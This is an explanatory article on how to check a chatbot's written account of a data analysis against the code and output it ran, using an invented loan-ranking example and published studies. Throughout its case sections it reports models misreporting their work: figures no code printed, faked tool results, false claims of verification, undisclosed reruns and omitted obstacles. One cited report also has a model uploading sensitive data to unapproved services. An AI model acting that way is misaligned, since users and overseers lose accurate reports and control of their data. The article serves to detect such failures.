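# When a chatbot's ranking of predictors disagrees with the code it wrote, and how to check its explanations

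## What is being compared: data, code, output and account

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write a program, run it and describe the result in ordinary language. Many people use them this way to analyse data. For instance, a user might upload a table and ask which facts about a borrower best predict whether the borrower will repay a loan. The chatbot writes and runs code that prints a list of scores, then writes a paragraph on which facts matter most. Sometimes the paragraph ranks the facts differently from the scores, so a user who reads only the paragraph gets a ranking that no calculation produced.

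To catch a disagreement between a chatbot's ranking and its code, a reader has to distinguish the data in the table, the code, the output (whatever the code printed or saved when it ran) and the account (the chatbot's prose about the result).

### Predictors, fitted models and importance scores

In a table of past loans, each row is one loan. The columns might give the loan's duration in months, its amount, the borrower's age, and whether the borrower defaulted (failed to repay as agreed). Default is the outcome, and the other columns are predictors, often called features.

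A fitted model is a rule that turns a loan's predictors into a prediction. A program sets the rule's adjustable numbers using past cases. In the simplest kind of model, the rule is a weighted sum, which adds a set number of risk points for each month of the loan's duration and another for each thousand borrowed. The program looks for the weights whose predictions come closest to what happened. Other kinds of model have no short list of weights to read. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, and nobody can tell by looking at it how much age affects its predictions.

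An importance score measures that reliance from outside. The measure in the example below is permutation importance, and scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page for a Python library, sets out how to compute it. Measure how well the fitted model predicts on some table of loans. Then shuffle one column, say age, so that each loan carries some other borrower's age while everything else stays put, and measure again. The drop in performance is the importance of age to this model. Since a single shuffle can be lucky, the program repeats it and reports the average drop along with the standard deviation, a measure of how much the drop varied from one shuffle to the next. If the model never relied on age, shuffling it costs nothing. (Rival measures use other formulas and can put the same predictors in another order.)

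A common measure of how well a model predicts yes-or-no outcomes is the AUC (area under the curve). Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, explains it as a probability. If you randomly pick one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the AUC is the probability that the model assigns the defaulter the higher risk. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If shuffling a column lowers the AUC by 0.062, the model ranks about six more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order.

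### From the question to the account

The example used below is invented, including its figures. Its five predictors come from a real table, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which lists twenty predictors for a thousand borrowers classed as good or bad credit risks. In the example, a user uploads a similar table and asks which of the five best predict default.

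The chatbot may reply without running any code. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Code execution tool*, says that Claude answers some requests directly, and it advises explicitly asking for code to be run in borderline cases. A model can also write that it will calculate something and then not do it. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) has an error category for this, in which an agent writes something like "let's compute" and goes straight to its answer. If no code ran, there is no output for the account to match, even if the account gives figures to several decimal places.

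Suppose the chatbot does write a program that reads the table, holds back some of the rows, fits a model to the rest, shuffles each column of the held-back rows in turn and prints the scores. Each step involves choices that the user did not make and may never hear about. When Evkaya and de Carvalho (2024), in *Using ChatGPT for Data Science Analyses*, asked ChatGPT for a correlation analysis of house prices, the reply left out which correlation coefficient ChatGPT had computed. They had to look at the executed function to find out.

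The program then runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the chatbot's operator provides. Programs often fail at first. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a model that rewrites and reruns faulty code until it works, and Google's *Code execution* gives a limit of five regenerations. One conversation can therefore contain several versions of the program and more than one set of numbers, so a checker has to find the run that the account describes.

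The model receives less of a program's results than most users would guess. In Anthropic's system, a command returns its printed text, any error messages and a code for success or failure. If the program saved the importance table to a file and printed nothing, the model does not have the scores until it opens that file. Claude does not even receive the list of files that the system captured for the user. The printed text can also be incomplete. The sample code in scikit-learn's manual prints a predictor only if its average importance is more than twice its standard deviation. With the invented scores below, that filter would drop age, and any figure the chatbot then gave for age would have no basis in the output.

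Output can also be a picture. Evkaya and de Carvalho had ChatGPT draw a grid of correlations for a table of laptop data. The grid showed a correlation of 0.68 between price and memory, but ChatGPT gave it as 0.74 in its comment on the chart.

That slip can happen because the account is new text, which a language model writes piece by piece. Each piece depends on the output, but also on the rest of the conversation, including the question and the code, and on what the model learned in training. According to its price list, Google bills the prompt, the code and the result as input, and then bills the summary that Gemini generates from them. OpenAI's system attaches a finished chart to a message as a file, next to sentences that the model has written about it. None of the three companies describes a built-in step that compares the finished prose with the output. A good model can reproduce a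 five-line table without error, but it does so by writing the numbers out again, and the same process can produce a different number or a different order.

In the running example, the program prints the importance scores shown here. The chatbot then writes that the checking account matters most, followed by duration, savings, amount and age.

| Predictor | Importance (loss in AUC) | Standard deviation over shuffles | Place in the output | Place in the account |
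|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | 0.062 | 0.006 | 1 | 2 |
| Checking account | 0.058 | 0.006 | 2 | 1 |
| Loan amount | 0.035 | 0.004 | 3 | 4 |
| Savings | 0.012 | 0.003 | 4 | 3 |
| Age | 0.004 | 0.003 | 5 | 5 |

Two neighbouring pairs have changed places, and the second swap is more serious than the first. Duration and checking account differ by 0.004, which is less than the standard deviation of either, so a single shuffle of each column could easily have reversed them. The averages are steadier than single shuffles, but how much steadier depends on how many shuffles the program ran. Amount and savings differ by 0.023. Shuffling the amounts reduces this model's performance almost three times as much as shuffling the savings, so a loan officer who believed the paragraph would wrongly think the model relied more on savings.

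### Three questions that need separate answers

It is tempting to ask simply whether the chatbot's ranking is correct. That runs together three questions with different answers and different tests:

1. Does the account match the output?
2. Is the output right about the fitted model?
3. Is the fitted model right about the world?

Comparing the account with the output checks whether the account is accurate, not whether the analysis was good. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents, which are language models that carry out long software jobs and then report on them. An agent can report an unfinished job accurately or a successful job inaccurately. The paper also separates two ways a claim can fail, and both apply to rankings. The records may contradict the claim, as the table contradicts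 "savings matter more than amount", or the claim may go further than the records do. "The checking account is a leading cause of default" goes too far because shuffling a column shows what a model relies on, not what causes default. Of the 435 work reports sampled, 37.24% had at least one unfaithful claim. Those reports were about software, so the figure does not give a rate for misreported importance scores, but it is high enough to make checking worthwhile.

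An account can match the output and still mislead if the output is wrong about the fitted model. For example, if the program sorts the scores from high to low but forgets to sort the names with them, it may print the score for duration beside the word "age". A chatbot that repeats this table reports the output faithfully but attributes scores to the wrong predictors. An account can also mislead when the code is correct but its output is misread. According to scikit-learn's manual, when two predictors are strongly correlated, shuffling one leaves the model with much of the same information in the other, so both get low scores. If the long loans in the table are also the large ones, duration and amount may each look less important than they are as a pair.

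A lender usually wants to know about borrowers, and a fitted model is only an attempt to capture them. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) uses "data-generating process" for the true relationship between predictors and outcome, which is generally unknown outside simulations. It points out that one common kind of importance score explains the model and not that process. A positive score of this kind means that the predictor is useful to this particular model.

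The gap can be sizeable even when every computation is correct. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) reports a simulation in which the true importance of one predictor was known to be 0.071. The predictor's importance was also 0.071 in a model of the same form as the simulated truth. It was 0.057, a fifth lower, in a plain linear model, which fitted the situation less well, because that model relied on the predictor less.

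*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) considers biologists who rank genes by importance scores to learn about the biology, not about a particular model. When predictors are correlated, some models rely on a few and leave out others that carry nearly the same information, while other models spread importance across them. The same importance measure recovered more of the true features from a model that spread importance. Even a faithful account of a correct table from the sparser model would therefore give a biologist a poorer list of genes.

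The data may not mean what its labels suggest. The German credit table has a corrected successor, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). According to its description, the original has "severe errors in the coding information". The older code table gives single men one code and divorced, separated or married women another. In the corrected version these groups share a code, so the column cannot be used to determine a borrower's sex. An importance score depends on the codes in the column and not on their labels, so an error in the code table makes explanations that rely on the wrong labels incorrect without changing the score. The loans also date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample has a much higher proportion of bad loans than the bank had.

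The answers to the three questions can differ in any combination. For example, the checking account may be the best single predictor of default among real borrowers. In that case, the chatbot in the running example is correct about borrowers when it ranks the checking account first, but it still misreports the output. The user asked what this analysis found and received a ranking that the analysis did not produce.

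### When the chatbot explains itself

So far the fitted model has been separate from the chatbot. It sits in the sandbox, the chatbot only reports on it, and anyone with the code and the data can shuffle its columns again. But if a user pastes in one applicant's details and asks the chatbot itself whether this person will default, the chatbot is the model making the prediction. If the user then asks which details weighed most, the chatbot's answer is a self-explanation, a statement of what drove its own judgement. There is no importance table to check that answer against, so testing it takes an experiment, such as changing the applicant's details and seeing whether the judgement changes.

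Both kinds of statement can occur in the same conversation. Suppose the user in the running example notices that savings and amount have swapped places and asks why. The chatbot might reply that it misread the table, or that it drew on what lenders generally find. Either reply is a self-explanation. The table shows that the order was wrong but not how the chatbot produced it, and a plausible reply is not evidence of how it did.

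### The order of the checks

The checks should begin with the record of the run, because the written account is a poor guide to what happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, in 59 to 96% of those incomplete runs the agent's final report claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, so reading the report more closely would not help much. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, compared two automated judges of AI research agents. The judge that saw only the transcript caught 63.5% of the failure patterns that human experts had marked. The judge that could also open the code, logs and data files caught 80.7%, but it also used a more detailed rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

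The first check on a ranking of predictors is whether code ran, and which run the account describes. The output should be saved immediately, because OpenAI discards a sandbox's contents after twenty minutes without use. The next step is to compare the account with the output, which for five predictors takes a minute and no statistics. If they disagree, the ranking should come from the output, but the remaining checks are still needed because the mismatch doesn't show that the output is correct. The code can then be read to check whether each score belongs to the predictor named beside it and whether the scores describe the model that the program fitted. The last check is whether the model is right about borrowers. This takes the most work and requires knowledge of where the data came from, which may be in neither the output nor the account.

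## Recorded cases where the report departed from the run

A chatbot's account of a run can go wrong in several ways. The chatbot may present code that it never ran, or run its code and then add a figure that the code never printed. It may describe a different run from the one the user has on file. Or its account may match the output, but the output is wrong. The clearest cases come from two tests in which people kept the execution logs and compared the chatbot's prose with them. In one test ChatGPT received three small tables, and in the other Claude received records from an eye hospital. Neither chatbot was asked for importance scores, but both tests include comparisons much like a ranking of predictors.

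### No code ran

In KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, a data scientist gave two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models three tables, with 40 orders, 59 rows of regional sales and 352 rows on Olympic athletes. Terra gave quick first answers, and Luna worked on the same files without time pressure. When asked which region performed best, one model named Asia-Pacific, with sales of 3.68 million dollars and 32% of all revenue. It showed a snippet of Python above these figures, but according to the session log, the snippet never ran. The region's sales actually total 3,675.49, in a column with no currency or unit, and make up 30.4% of revenue.

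The digits 3.68 are correct, which is unlikely to be luck. With only 59 rows to read, the model may have added up the column without code and then assumed that the figures were in thousands of dollars. It was also right that Asia-Pacific has the largest total. So an account written without running any code can still contain correct digits and correctly identify the largest total, but a reader can't tell which parts to trust.

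KDnuggets intended the other session without code as a check. In a first answer about the athletes, the model had compared the average height of medallists (176.5 cm) with that of everyone else (176.2 cm) and concluded that height barely matters. KDnuggets pasted that answer into a fresh session, attached the file and asked the model to verify every number. The model ran no code but reported averages of 176.4 and 175.5 cm, called the original 176.2 a major error and rewrote the conclusion to say that taller athletes do seem to win more medals. No consistent grouping of the file gives 175.5. The review also missed a real defect in the first answer, which compared only 126 of the 352 rows because the other 226 have no height.

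Language models can also fake the output itself. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that earlier Claude models often wrote out a tool call and a result as if a shell or database had really run. It is summarising part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results published with the model. KDnuggets' rule of thumb, that numbers inside a code block are computed and numbers around it are written by the model, therefore holds only if the block came from the sandbox.

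On prompts about capabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided this kind of invention 26.0% of the time and Mythos Preview 84.8%. Mythos Preview would say that it lacked the tool and suggest another way. The difference between the models is large, but the prompts target this failure, so the figures don't show how often it happens in an ordinary session with a working sandbox.

A chatbot can falsely claim to have checked something, just as it can falsely claim to have computed it. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists failures from Anthropic's card for a later model, including a fabricated verification and a case in which Claude said it was watching over proposed code changes when it wasn't. These are single incidents with no rate given, but they are reason enough not to accept "I have checked the ranking against the output" without a record of the check.

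### Figures that no code produced

KDnuggets describes a session in which a model ran code on a table of 40 orders, 18 of which had no delivery date. The model ended its reply by cautioning that only 22 of 50 orders had delivery dates and that 28 were still pending. According to the article, no code in that session computed or printed 50 or 28. The article's weekly counts also add up to 40 orders (15, 15 and 10) and 22 deliveries (12, 7 and 3).

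A reader who checks the subtraction will find nothing wrong, since 50 minus 22 is 28. Importance scores that a chatbot has turned into percentages can be falsely reassuring in the same way, because invented shares can add up to exactly 100%.

GPT-5.6 Luna made a similar mistake after running its queries on the sales table. It wrote that Asia-Pacific's sales were more than 60% above those of US West and US East combined. The two US regions total 3,575.70, which Asia-Pacific exceeds by only 2.8%. In the same passage, the model correctly put Asia-Pacific 32% ahead of northern Europe. Asia-Pacific does rank first, so checking only the order would miss the error.

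The KDnuggets test shows that a model can invent a figure right after running correct code. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because KDnuggets doesn't state how many runs it made, and its tables come from interview questions with traps such as duplicate rows and blank dates.

OpenAI has published a rate for a much wider class of behaviour. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI looked at real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 1 in 400 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so invented results can account for only some of these cases, at least among those OpenAI detected. But many coding tasks have no numerical result to misreport, so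 the rate of invented results could be higher among data analyses.

### Summaries and logs from an eye hospital

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared prose with logs more carefully. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data behind a published study of 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The study had measured how soon an eye reached good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard chart), how long it kept that vision, and how soon its vision declined to 35 letters or fewer. The study's researchers had also released their code, so Wu and colleagues had a reference result for each step.

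They ran Claude 27 times, in three modes. In Chat, Claude holds a conversation and has no independent access to files or scripts. In Code, it writes programs and runs them on the user's computer. In Cowork, it may also choose the programming language and the method of analysis. They used three prompts in each mode, three times each. These asked Claude only for research questions, to write a statistical plan and carry it out, or to follow a plan they supplied. The nine runs about research questions had no results to report. One of the other eighteen failed completely, which left seventeen.

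Each of those runs produced a plain summary of the results and a narrative in the style of a journal article. Wu and colleagues compared each summary line by line with the run's execution log, and nearly all the summaries matched.

Seventeen runs without a copying error are encouraging, but they can't rule out a sizeable error rate. If Claude miscopied a figure in 16% of such runs, it would still complete seventeen in a row without miscopying any about one time in twenty. The runs were also not fully independent, because repeated runs in the same mode often made identical mistakes. They all used one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned by hand.

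Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate of unfaithful reports among coding agents than Wu and colleagues found with Claude, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues examined what agents claimed about their work, while Wu and colleagues mainly examined whether Claude had copied figures correctly from a log.

A clinician then rated the seventeen narratives on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published study. Eight were satisfactory on all three, seven had minor issues and two had notable errors. The nine with issues or errors did not necessarily misreport their runs, because the clinician compared them with the published study and not with the log. For example, one narrative reported that age had no significant effect on reaching good vision, but the published study had found a significant effect. If that run's own output showed no significant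 effect, the narrative reported it accurately.

### A summary of a different run

In one Chat run, Claude's plan treated an eye's starting vision as a number measured in steps of five letters. Its script split vision into categories instead and crashed. A corrected version then ran, and Claude summarised that run without mentioning the crash or the correction.

Every figure in such a summary may match the log of some run, but a colleague who runs the saved script may be unable to reproduce the figures. This mismatch could be harder to notice in a ranking of predictors, because two versions of a program may both finish and print full tables of importance scores in slightly different orders.

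Wu and colleagues recorded one undisclosed rerun in seventeen, too few to estimate a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a similar behavior in newer models in its "Blocker Deception" section. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's overview, in which OpenAI found both new models "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. An unmentioned crash is one such obstacle. The comparison doesn't give a rate and isn't specific to data analysis, but it suggests that newer models won't automatically be more forthcoming about failed runs.

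### Faithful accounts of wrong outputs

Many of the errors that Wu and colleagues found were in the output before Claude wrote about it. When Claude had to write its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs analysed 5,794 eyes, compared with 5,978 in the published study. The code dropped 184 eyes because it used "more than" where the reference used "at least". The program still ran, and the log contained no warning.

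Another error concerned which predictors were in the model. In their plan, Wu and colleagues instructed Claude to leave out the number of injections and explained why. They also described a table layout with one row for each stretch of an eye's follow-up. In every run that used this layout, Claude included the number of injections anyway, so the plan's list of predictors was wrong for those runs.

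The extra predictor could also change the hazard ratios for the other predictors. In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.434, meaning that an eye that started five letters better reached good vision at 1.434 times the rate. In three Chat and Code runs with the extra predictor, the ratio was between 1.22 and 1.26.

Some output was correct but easy to misread. Several runs measured starting vision in single letters, so their logs printed a hazard ratio of 1.075, which Claude copied accurately. Over five letters, the same effect gives a ratio of about 1.44 (1.075 to the fifth power). The choice of unit matters if someone ranks the predictors by how far their printed ratios are from 1. In the published study, each additional five years of age multiplied the rate of reaching good vision by 0.88, a fall of 12%. Vision therefore ranks above age when it is measured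 in steps of five letters, but below age when it is measured in single letters, because each letter raises the rate by only 7.5%.

The most serious wrong output came from a Cowork run. Claude's Python program split the follow-up into too many pieces, producing 83,088 rows where the reference had 35,949. The estimated effect of starting vision on how long an eye kept good vision was reversed. Claude reported that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time, and gave a confident explanation for it.

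The same run had a concordance of 0.867 for reaching good vision, against 0.749 in the reference analysis. Concordance, which is related to the AUC, measures how often the model correctly picks which of two eyes will reach the outcome sooner. The faulty analysis therefore scored higher than the correct one on the usual measure of quality. Wu and colleagues suggest checking the number of rows in the log, which here was more than double what it should have been.

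KDnuggets found errors of this kind in its table of orders. When it asked for the average delivery time, ChatGPT answered 2.6 days, the figure its code had printed. The code had counted from the day each parcel left the warehouse. The average is 6.09 days when counted from the day of the order, which is the wait a customer experiences.

ChatGPT also reported that shipping was getting faster, based on a drop in the average from 3.2 days in the first week to 1.0 in the third. Seven of the ten orders from the third week had not arrived yet, so that week's average included only orders that had arrived quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna identified this problem unprompted when it had no time pressure.

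KDnuggets then asked the model to review the reply in a new session. This time the model ran code and corrected the invented 50 and 28 to 40 and 18. It approved the delivery time and the trend, which matched what the code had calculated.

The sales table shows how this can affect a ranking. Asia-Pacific has the highest total sales, but it has 15 years of data and other regions have fewer. US West has the highest average sales per year, at 290.9, compared with 245.0 for Asia-Pacific. A chatbot could report the totals accurately and still name the wrong region to a manager who wanted to know which region sells the most in a typical year.

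### The claimed drug effect

The other narrative with a notable error came from a different Cowork run. Claude wrote that the choice of drug significantly affected how soon eyes reached good vision, and concluded that aflibercept was superior. The published study found no drug effect on that outcome.

It is less clear whether Claude also contradicted its own output. Wu and colleagues class the claim as an error between script and narrative, which suggests the error was in the prose. But the contradiction they describe is with the published study, and they leave open whether Claude "hallucinated significance or overinterpreted finding". Their article doesn't give the run's estimate for the drug.

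This run analysed the smaller group of 5,794 eyes, so its output could have differed from the published result. But a Code run with the same number of eyes correctly reported that the drug made no significant difference to reaching good vision, so the missing eyes alone probably don't explain the claim. Results for the drug did vary between runs. One run reported no significant drug effect on any outcome, although the published study had found one on the decline to poor vision. This run's log may therefore show a significant effect, and checking the drug's hazard ratio and its margin of error there would settle the question. Until that is done, the case is a wrong claim about a drug and only a suspected misreport of an output.

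### Where the errors arose

Wu and colleagues sorted the errors into eleven patterns by the step at which each one arose.

| Step | Error patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | Same gaps in every plan from one mode; vague wording | A plan said that the number of injections "may be used" |
| From plan to analysis | Script departs from plan; wrong boundary for including eyes; unrequested change of programming language; poor clinical judgement; no check of the model's assumptions | The strict inequality dropped 184 eyes |
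| From script to results summary | Undisclosed rerun after a crash; misleading text from a biased result | Claude summarised the corrected run only |
| From script to narrative | Unsupported clinical claim; confident explanation of a paradox | Claude concluded that aflibercept was superior |

Seven of the eleven patterns arise before the chatbot writes about its results, so checking only the prose against the log would have missed most of the problems in this study. The other four patterns come from three runs, because the reversed effect of starting vision accounts for two of them.

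Wu and colleagues listed the error patterns they happened to see, even those that appeared in only one run, so the list is a poor guide to how common each error is. It doesn't include a swapped ranking, possibly because none occurred or because hazard ratios in a medical report aren't usually ranked.

### Printed figures against remembered ones

Wu and colleagues tested whether Claude could have "corrected" its output with figures it already knew. In separate sessions with no files attached, they asked Claude about the published study, and it gave the published count of 5,978 eyes and hazard ratio of 1.43. In the runs, its code printed 5,794 eyes and, in one run, a ratio of 1.329. Claude's summaries used the figures from its code, even though the published ones were right.

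The reversed effect of starting vision fits this too. Claude noticed the result was strange, but called it a paradox and kept it. The reader would have been better off if Claude had distrusted its output.

This is evidence against the idea that prior expectations routinely displace printed numbers, but the test is narrow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a live web search may have helped Claude retrieve the published figures. If so, Claude may not have recalled them during the runs. An exact count from a single paper also differs from a general belief, such as that the state of a checking account matters a great deal to lenders. Wu and colleagues conclude that the summaries relied exclusively on the logs, but their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong while the source of the drug claim remains unknown.

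## Why the account departs from the numbers

A language model can rank predictors without seeing any data, because its training text covers loans, illnesses and exams at length. Its guesses are often good. When a chatbot's account disagrees with its output, the account may include such a guess. A model can also distort its account to justify a decision, or misread a chart, and each of these causes leaves different evidence.

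### Rankings from names alone

In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) measured how good the guesses are. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 the names of the outcome and one predictor at a time, and asked for an importance score between 0 and 1. None of the models saw the data. They then fitted an ordinary prediction model to only the highest-scoring predictors and measured how well it predicted. Across fourteen small tables, including the German credit data, GPT-4's picks did about as well as those of the LASSO, a standard method that selects predictors by fitting a model to the data.

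GPT-4 can't have memorised all the tables, because four of them came out after its training data ended. On one of those four, a table about YouTube, its picks beat those of the LASSO, the best conventional method on that table. Smaller models were less reliable. The smallest Llama 2 also did well on the YouTube table, but its picks for a basketball table were close to random.

These models are old now, but the result explains why a ranking from names alone is hard to spot. It usually looks right and is often nearly right, so a loan officer who expects the checking account to come first won't question a paragraph that puts it first. But two tables can share column names and contain quite different patterns, as Jeong and colleagues point out. For example, if one lender has already turned away everyone with an overdrawn account, the checking account may predict very little among the remaining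 borrowers.

Jeong and colleagues compared the guessed scores with six conventional measures, including permutation importance. The larger models' scores generally agreed better with these measures but didn't consistently follow any one of them. A chatbot that calls such scores "permutation importance" is mislabeling them, even if the order is plausible.

In *Explainable Feature Engineering in Health Data Science*, Behkamal, Rezaei and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o real tables and got similarly sensible lists. One table covered 19,055 shoulder replacements, and the outcome to predict was an unplanned second operation within 30 days. Three conventional methods all selected sex, age, smoking, steroid use and body mass index. ChatGPT's list of eight predictors included all of these except steroid use.

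The rest of the list was weaker. ChatGPT ranked race fourth and ethnicity fifth, although none of the five experts on the study's panel thought either important. It left out dialysis, which all five had chosen. Behkamal and colleagues report ChatGPT's ranks but no scores, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT calculated anything.

The clearest sign that the chatbot ranked the predictors from their names is that no code had printed importance scores before it gave the ranking. Round scores such as 0.9 and 0.7 are a weaker sign. A real calculation seldom produces a column of round numbers, and the largest loss in AUC in the running example is only 0.062.

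### Expectation against the table

A model can have the computed scores in its prompt and still write what it would have guessed without them. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) were the first to demonstrate this with importance tables, in *How good is my story?*, by giving language models deliberately falsified ones.

The tables contained SHAP values. A SHAP value is a predictor's contribution to one prediction, averaged over the orders in which the predictors could be added. Its size determines the predictor's rank, and its sign shows which way the predictor moved the prediction. In a table about loans, a positive value might mean the predictor moved the prediction towards default, and a negative value away from it.

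Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues took 60 predictions about football matches, German loans and school students. For each prediction, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large the four predictors with the largest SHAP values and asked for about ten sentences that made the order and directions clear. When given true SHAP tables, the models each got at least 96% of the directions right and put between 82% and 97.5% of the predictors in the right position. The researchers also wrote accounts from the same instructions and got 94 to 97% of positions right, so people make some of these mistakes too.

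Next they reversed the order of the four predictors and flipped every sign in the table before showing it to the models. They scored the accounts against the true table, so a model that copied the altered table would get nearly every direction wrong. Given the models' usual error rate, about 4% of directions should have matched the true table by accident. The actual share was 15 to 18% for Mistral Large and about 30% for GPT-4o and Llama.

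Some claims in the false tables were absurd, such as that scoring five goals lowers a team's chance of the man-of-the-match award. In the school student data, the models most often restored the original direction for past class failures, where the false direction is hardest to defend. This fits the idea that models correct claims that look unreasonable, though Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

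The models restored the original order of importance much less often than the original directions. At most 6% of predictors ended up in their true positions. This is probably because the reversed order was rarely absurd. All four predictors mattered, and few people have firm views on whether goals matter more than shots. The experiment is good evidence that a model may change an implausible direction, but little evidence that it will change a rank.

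### How often models reorder a true table

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, report error rates for unaltered tables. They used data on German loans, employees in Saudi Arabia, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. For each dataset, they fitted a random forest and picked 100 people for whom it predicted a bad outcome, which led to a decision such as a refused loan. Five language models then had to explain each decision to the person concerned in at most 250 words.

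The prompt contained the person's details and the three predictors with the largest SHAP values, in order, under a heading containing the words "Ranked by Influence". It also included instructions to discuss the ranking but not to quote the SHAP values. The task resembles the last step of a chatbot's data analysis, but none of the models wrote or ran code. A separate language model extracted the claims from each account for scoring. All figures in the table below are percentages.

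| Model | Positions right | Directions right | Personal details right | Positions right, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 80.5 | 89.7 | 95.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 72.8 | 76.2 | 92.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5 | 71.2 | 95.5 | 74.0 |

These percentages understate how often a reader would find a misordered account. Each account ranks three predictors, and a single swap misplaces two of them. If every faulty account contained exactly one swap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have misordered about one account in nine overall, and about one in four for the German loans. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini date from 2025 and 2024, so newer models may well do better.

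In 82% of the ranking errors, the account listed the correct three predictors in the wrong order. The two smallest models made almost all of the errors that included a predictor from outside the top three. A reader who checks only that the right predictors appear will therefore miss most ranking errors.

One error closely matches the running example. With the German loans, GPT-4o-mini sometimes put the checking account first when another predictor ranked higher, apparently because lenders are known to care about it. It can't have put the account first for every applicant, because that would have been correct for only about half of the hundred applicants in the study, and GPT-4o-mini named the correct top predictor for about 80. The error presumably occurred when the checking account ranked second or third, and it would explain at most about 20 wrong first places.

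Van den Bulck and colleagues were mainly interested in whether such errors affect different groups equally, and this one affected women more often. The checking account was the top predictor for 38% of the women and 57% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o-mini named the right top predictor for 65% of the women and 90% of the men.

In the most one-sided case, GPT-4o-mini reversed the direction of a factor's effect. One to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour in the employee data, but the model presented it as a reason for refusing promotion in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

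Young employees have less experience, so a prejudice about age could have produced the same errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this by relabelling the young employees as older and changing nothing else. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the direction of the most important predictor barely changed, from 34% to 32%, so the errors came from the figure for experience.

Some predictors in the German loan data are similarly misleading. Having no checking account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" sounds bad, but in this model each could count in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o-mini never described these favourable cases correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got 80 to 94% of them right, which is still well below Claude's usual accuracy on directions.

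Expectation probably doesn't explain all the reordering. The study found seven statistically significant differences in rank accuracy between groups or versions of the prompt. It attributes three to the checking account and describes the cause of the other four as unclear.

Some swaps may come simply from the way people lay out an explanation. In one published account, Claude describes two predictors that counted against a loan applicant, then turns to the third with "On a more positive note". That order was correct. If the favourable predictor had ranked second, the same layout would have put it third, without any belief about lending causing the swap.

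Vague instructions probably contribute too. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tried a short prompt that asked for an account without stressing order and direction. The share of correct positions fell from 82–93% to 64–80%, depending on the model. Some positions were counted as errors because nobody could deduce an order from the account. A user who pastes in a table and types "summarise this" is giving a prompt much like the short one.

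When a chatbot misranks predictors because of its prior expectations, its errors tend to move the ranking closer to what an informed person would have guessed before seeing the data. The chatbot may also justify a rank with a general remark about lenders instead of a score. Neither sign is conclusive, because a correct ranking can show the same signs.

### Reasons that fit the outcome

An explanation of a decision sounds odd if nothing in it supports the decision. In the Van den Bulck study, when that support was missing, the models sometimes supplied it themselves.

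The clearest cases come from the Portuguese schools, where a predicted risk of 10% or more put a student in remedial classes. Many students met that threshold even though their strongest predictors pointed towards passing, and for a third of the sampled students, all three listed predictors did. An accurate account would have told such a student that the main factors were in their favour but their predicted risk was still at least 10%.

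Ministral 14B and Mistral Large instead described strengths as risks. They told students who had never failed a class things like "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The prompt is a more likely cause than expectation, because nobody expects a clean record to be a bad sign. The prompt asked why the student had to take remedial classes, and the models produced a reason.

In 86% of the wrong directions across the whole study, the account presented a favourable predictor as a reason for an unfavourable decision. The smaller models did this with 51 to 59% of favourable predictors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. In many cases, expectations about a predictor and the need to justify the decision favour the same direction. Short work experience, for instance, sounds like a weakness and would also help justify a refusal.

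GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts too. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and added that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It made this error in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt left out sex, age and health, and in 6 of 38 when the prompt included them. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat it as fabrication. GPT-4o-mini may instead have misread the prompt, which gave the figures for employees with a favourable result next to the employee's own, because the false value was the most common one in that group. Neither explanation accounts for why the error was more frequent when the prompt left out sex, age and health.

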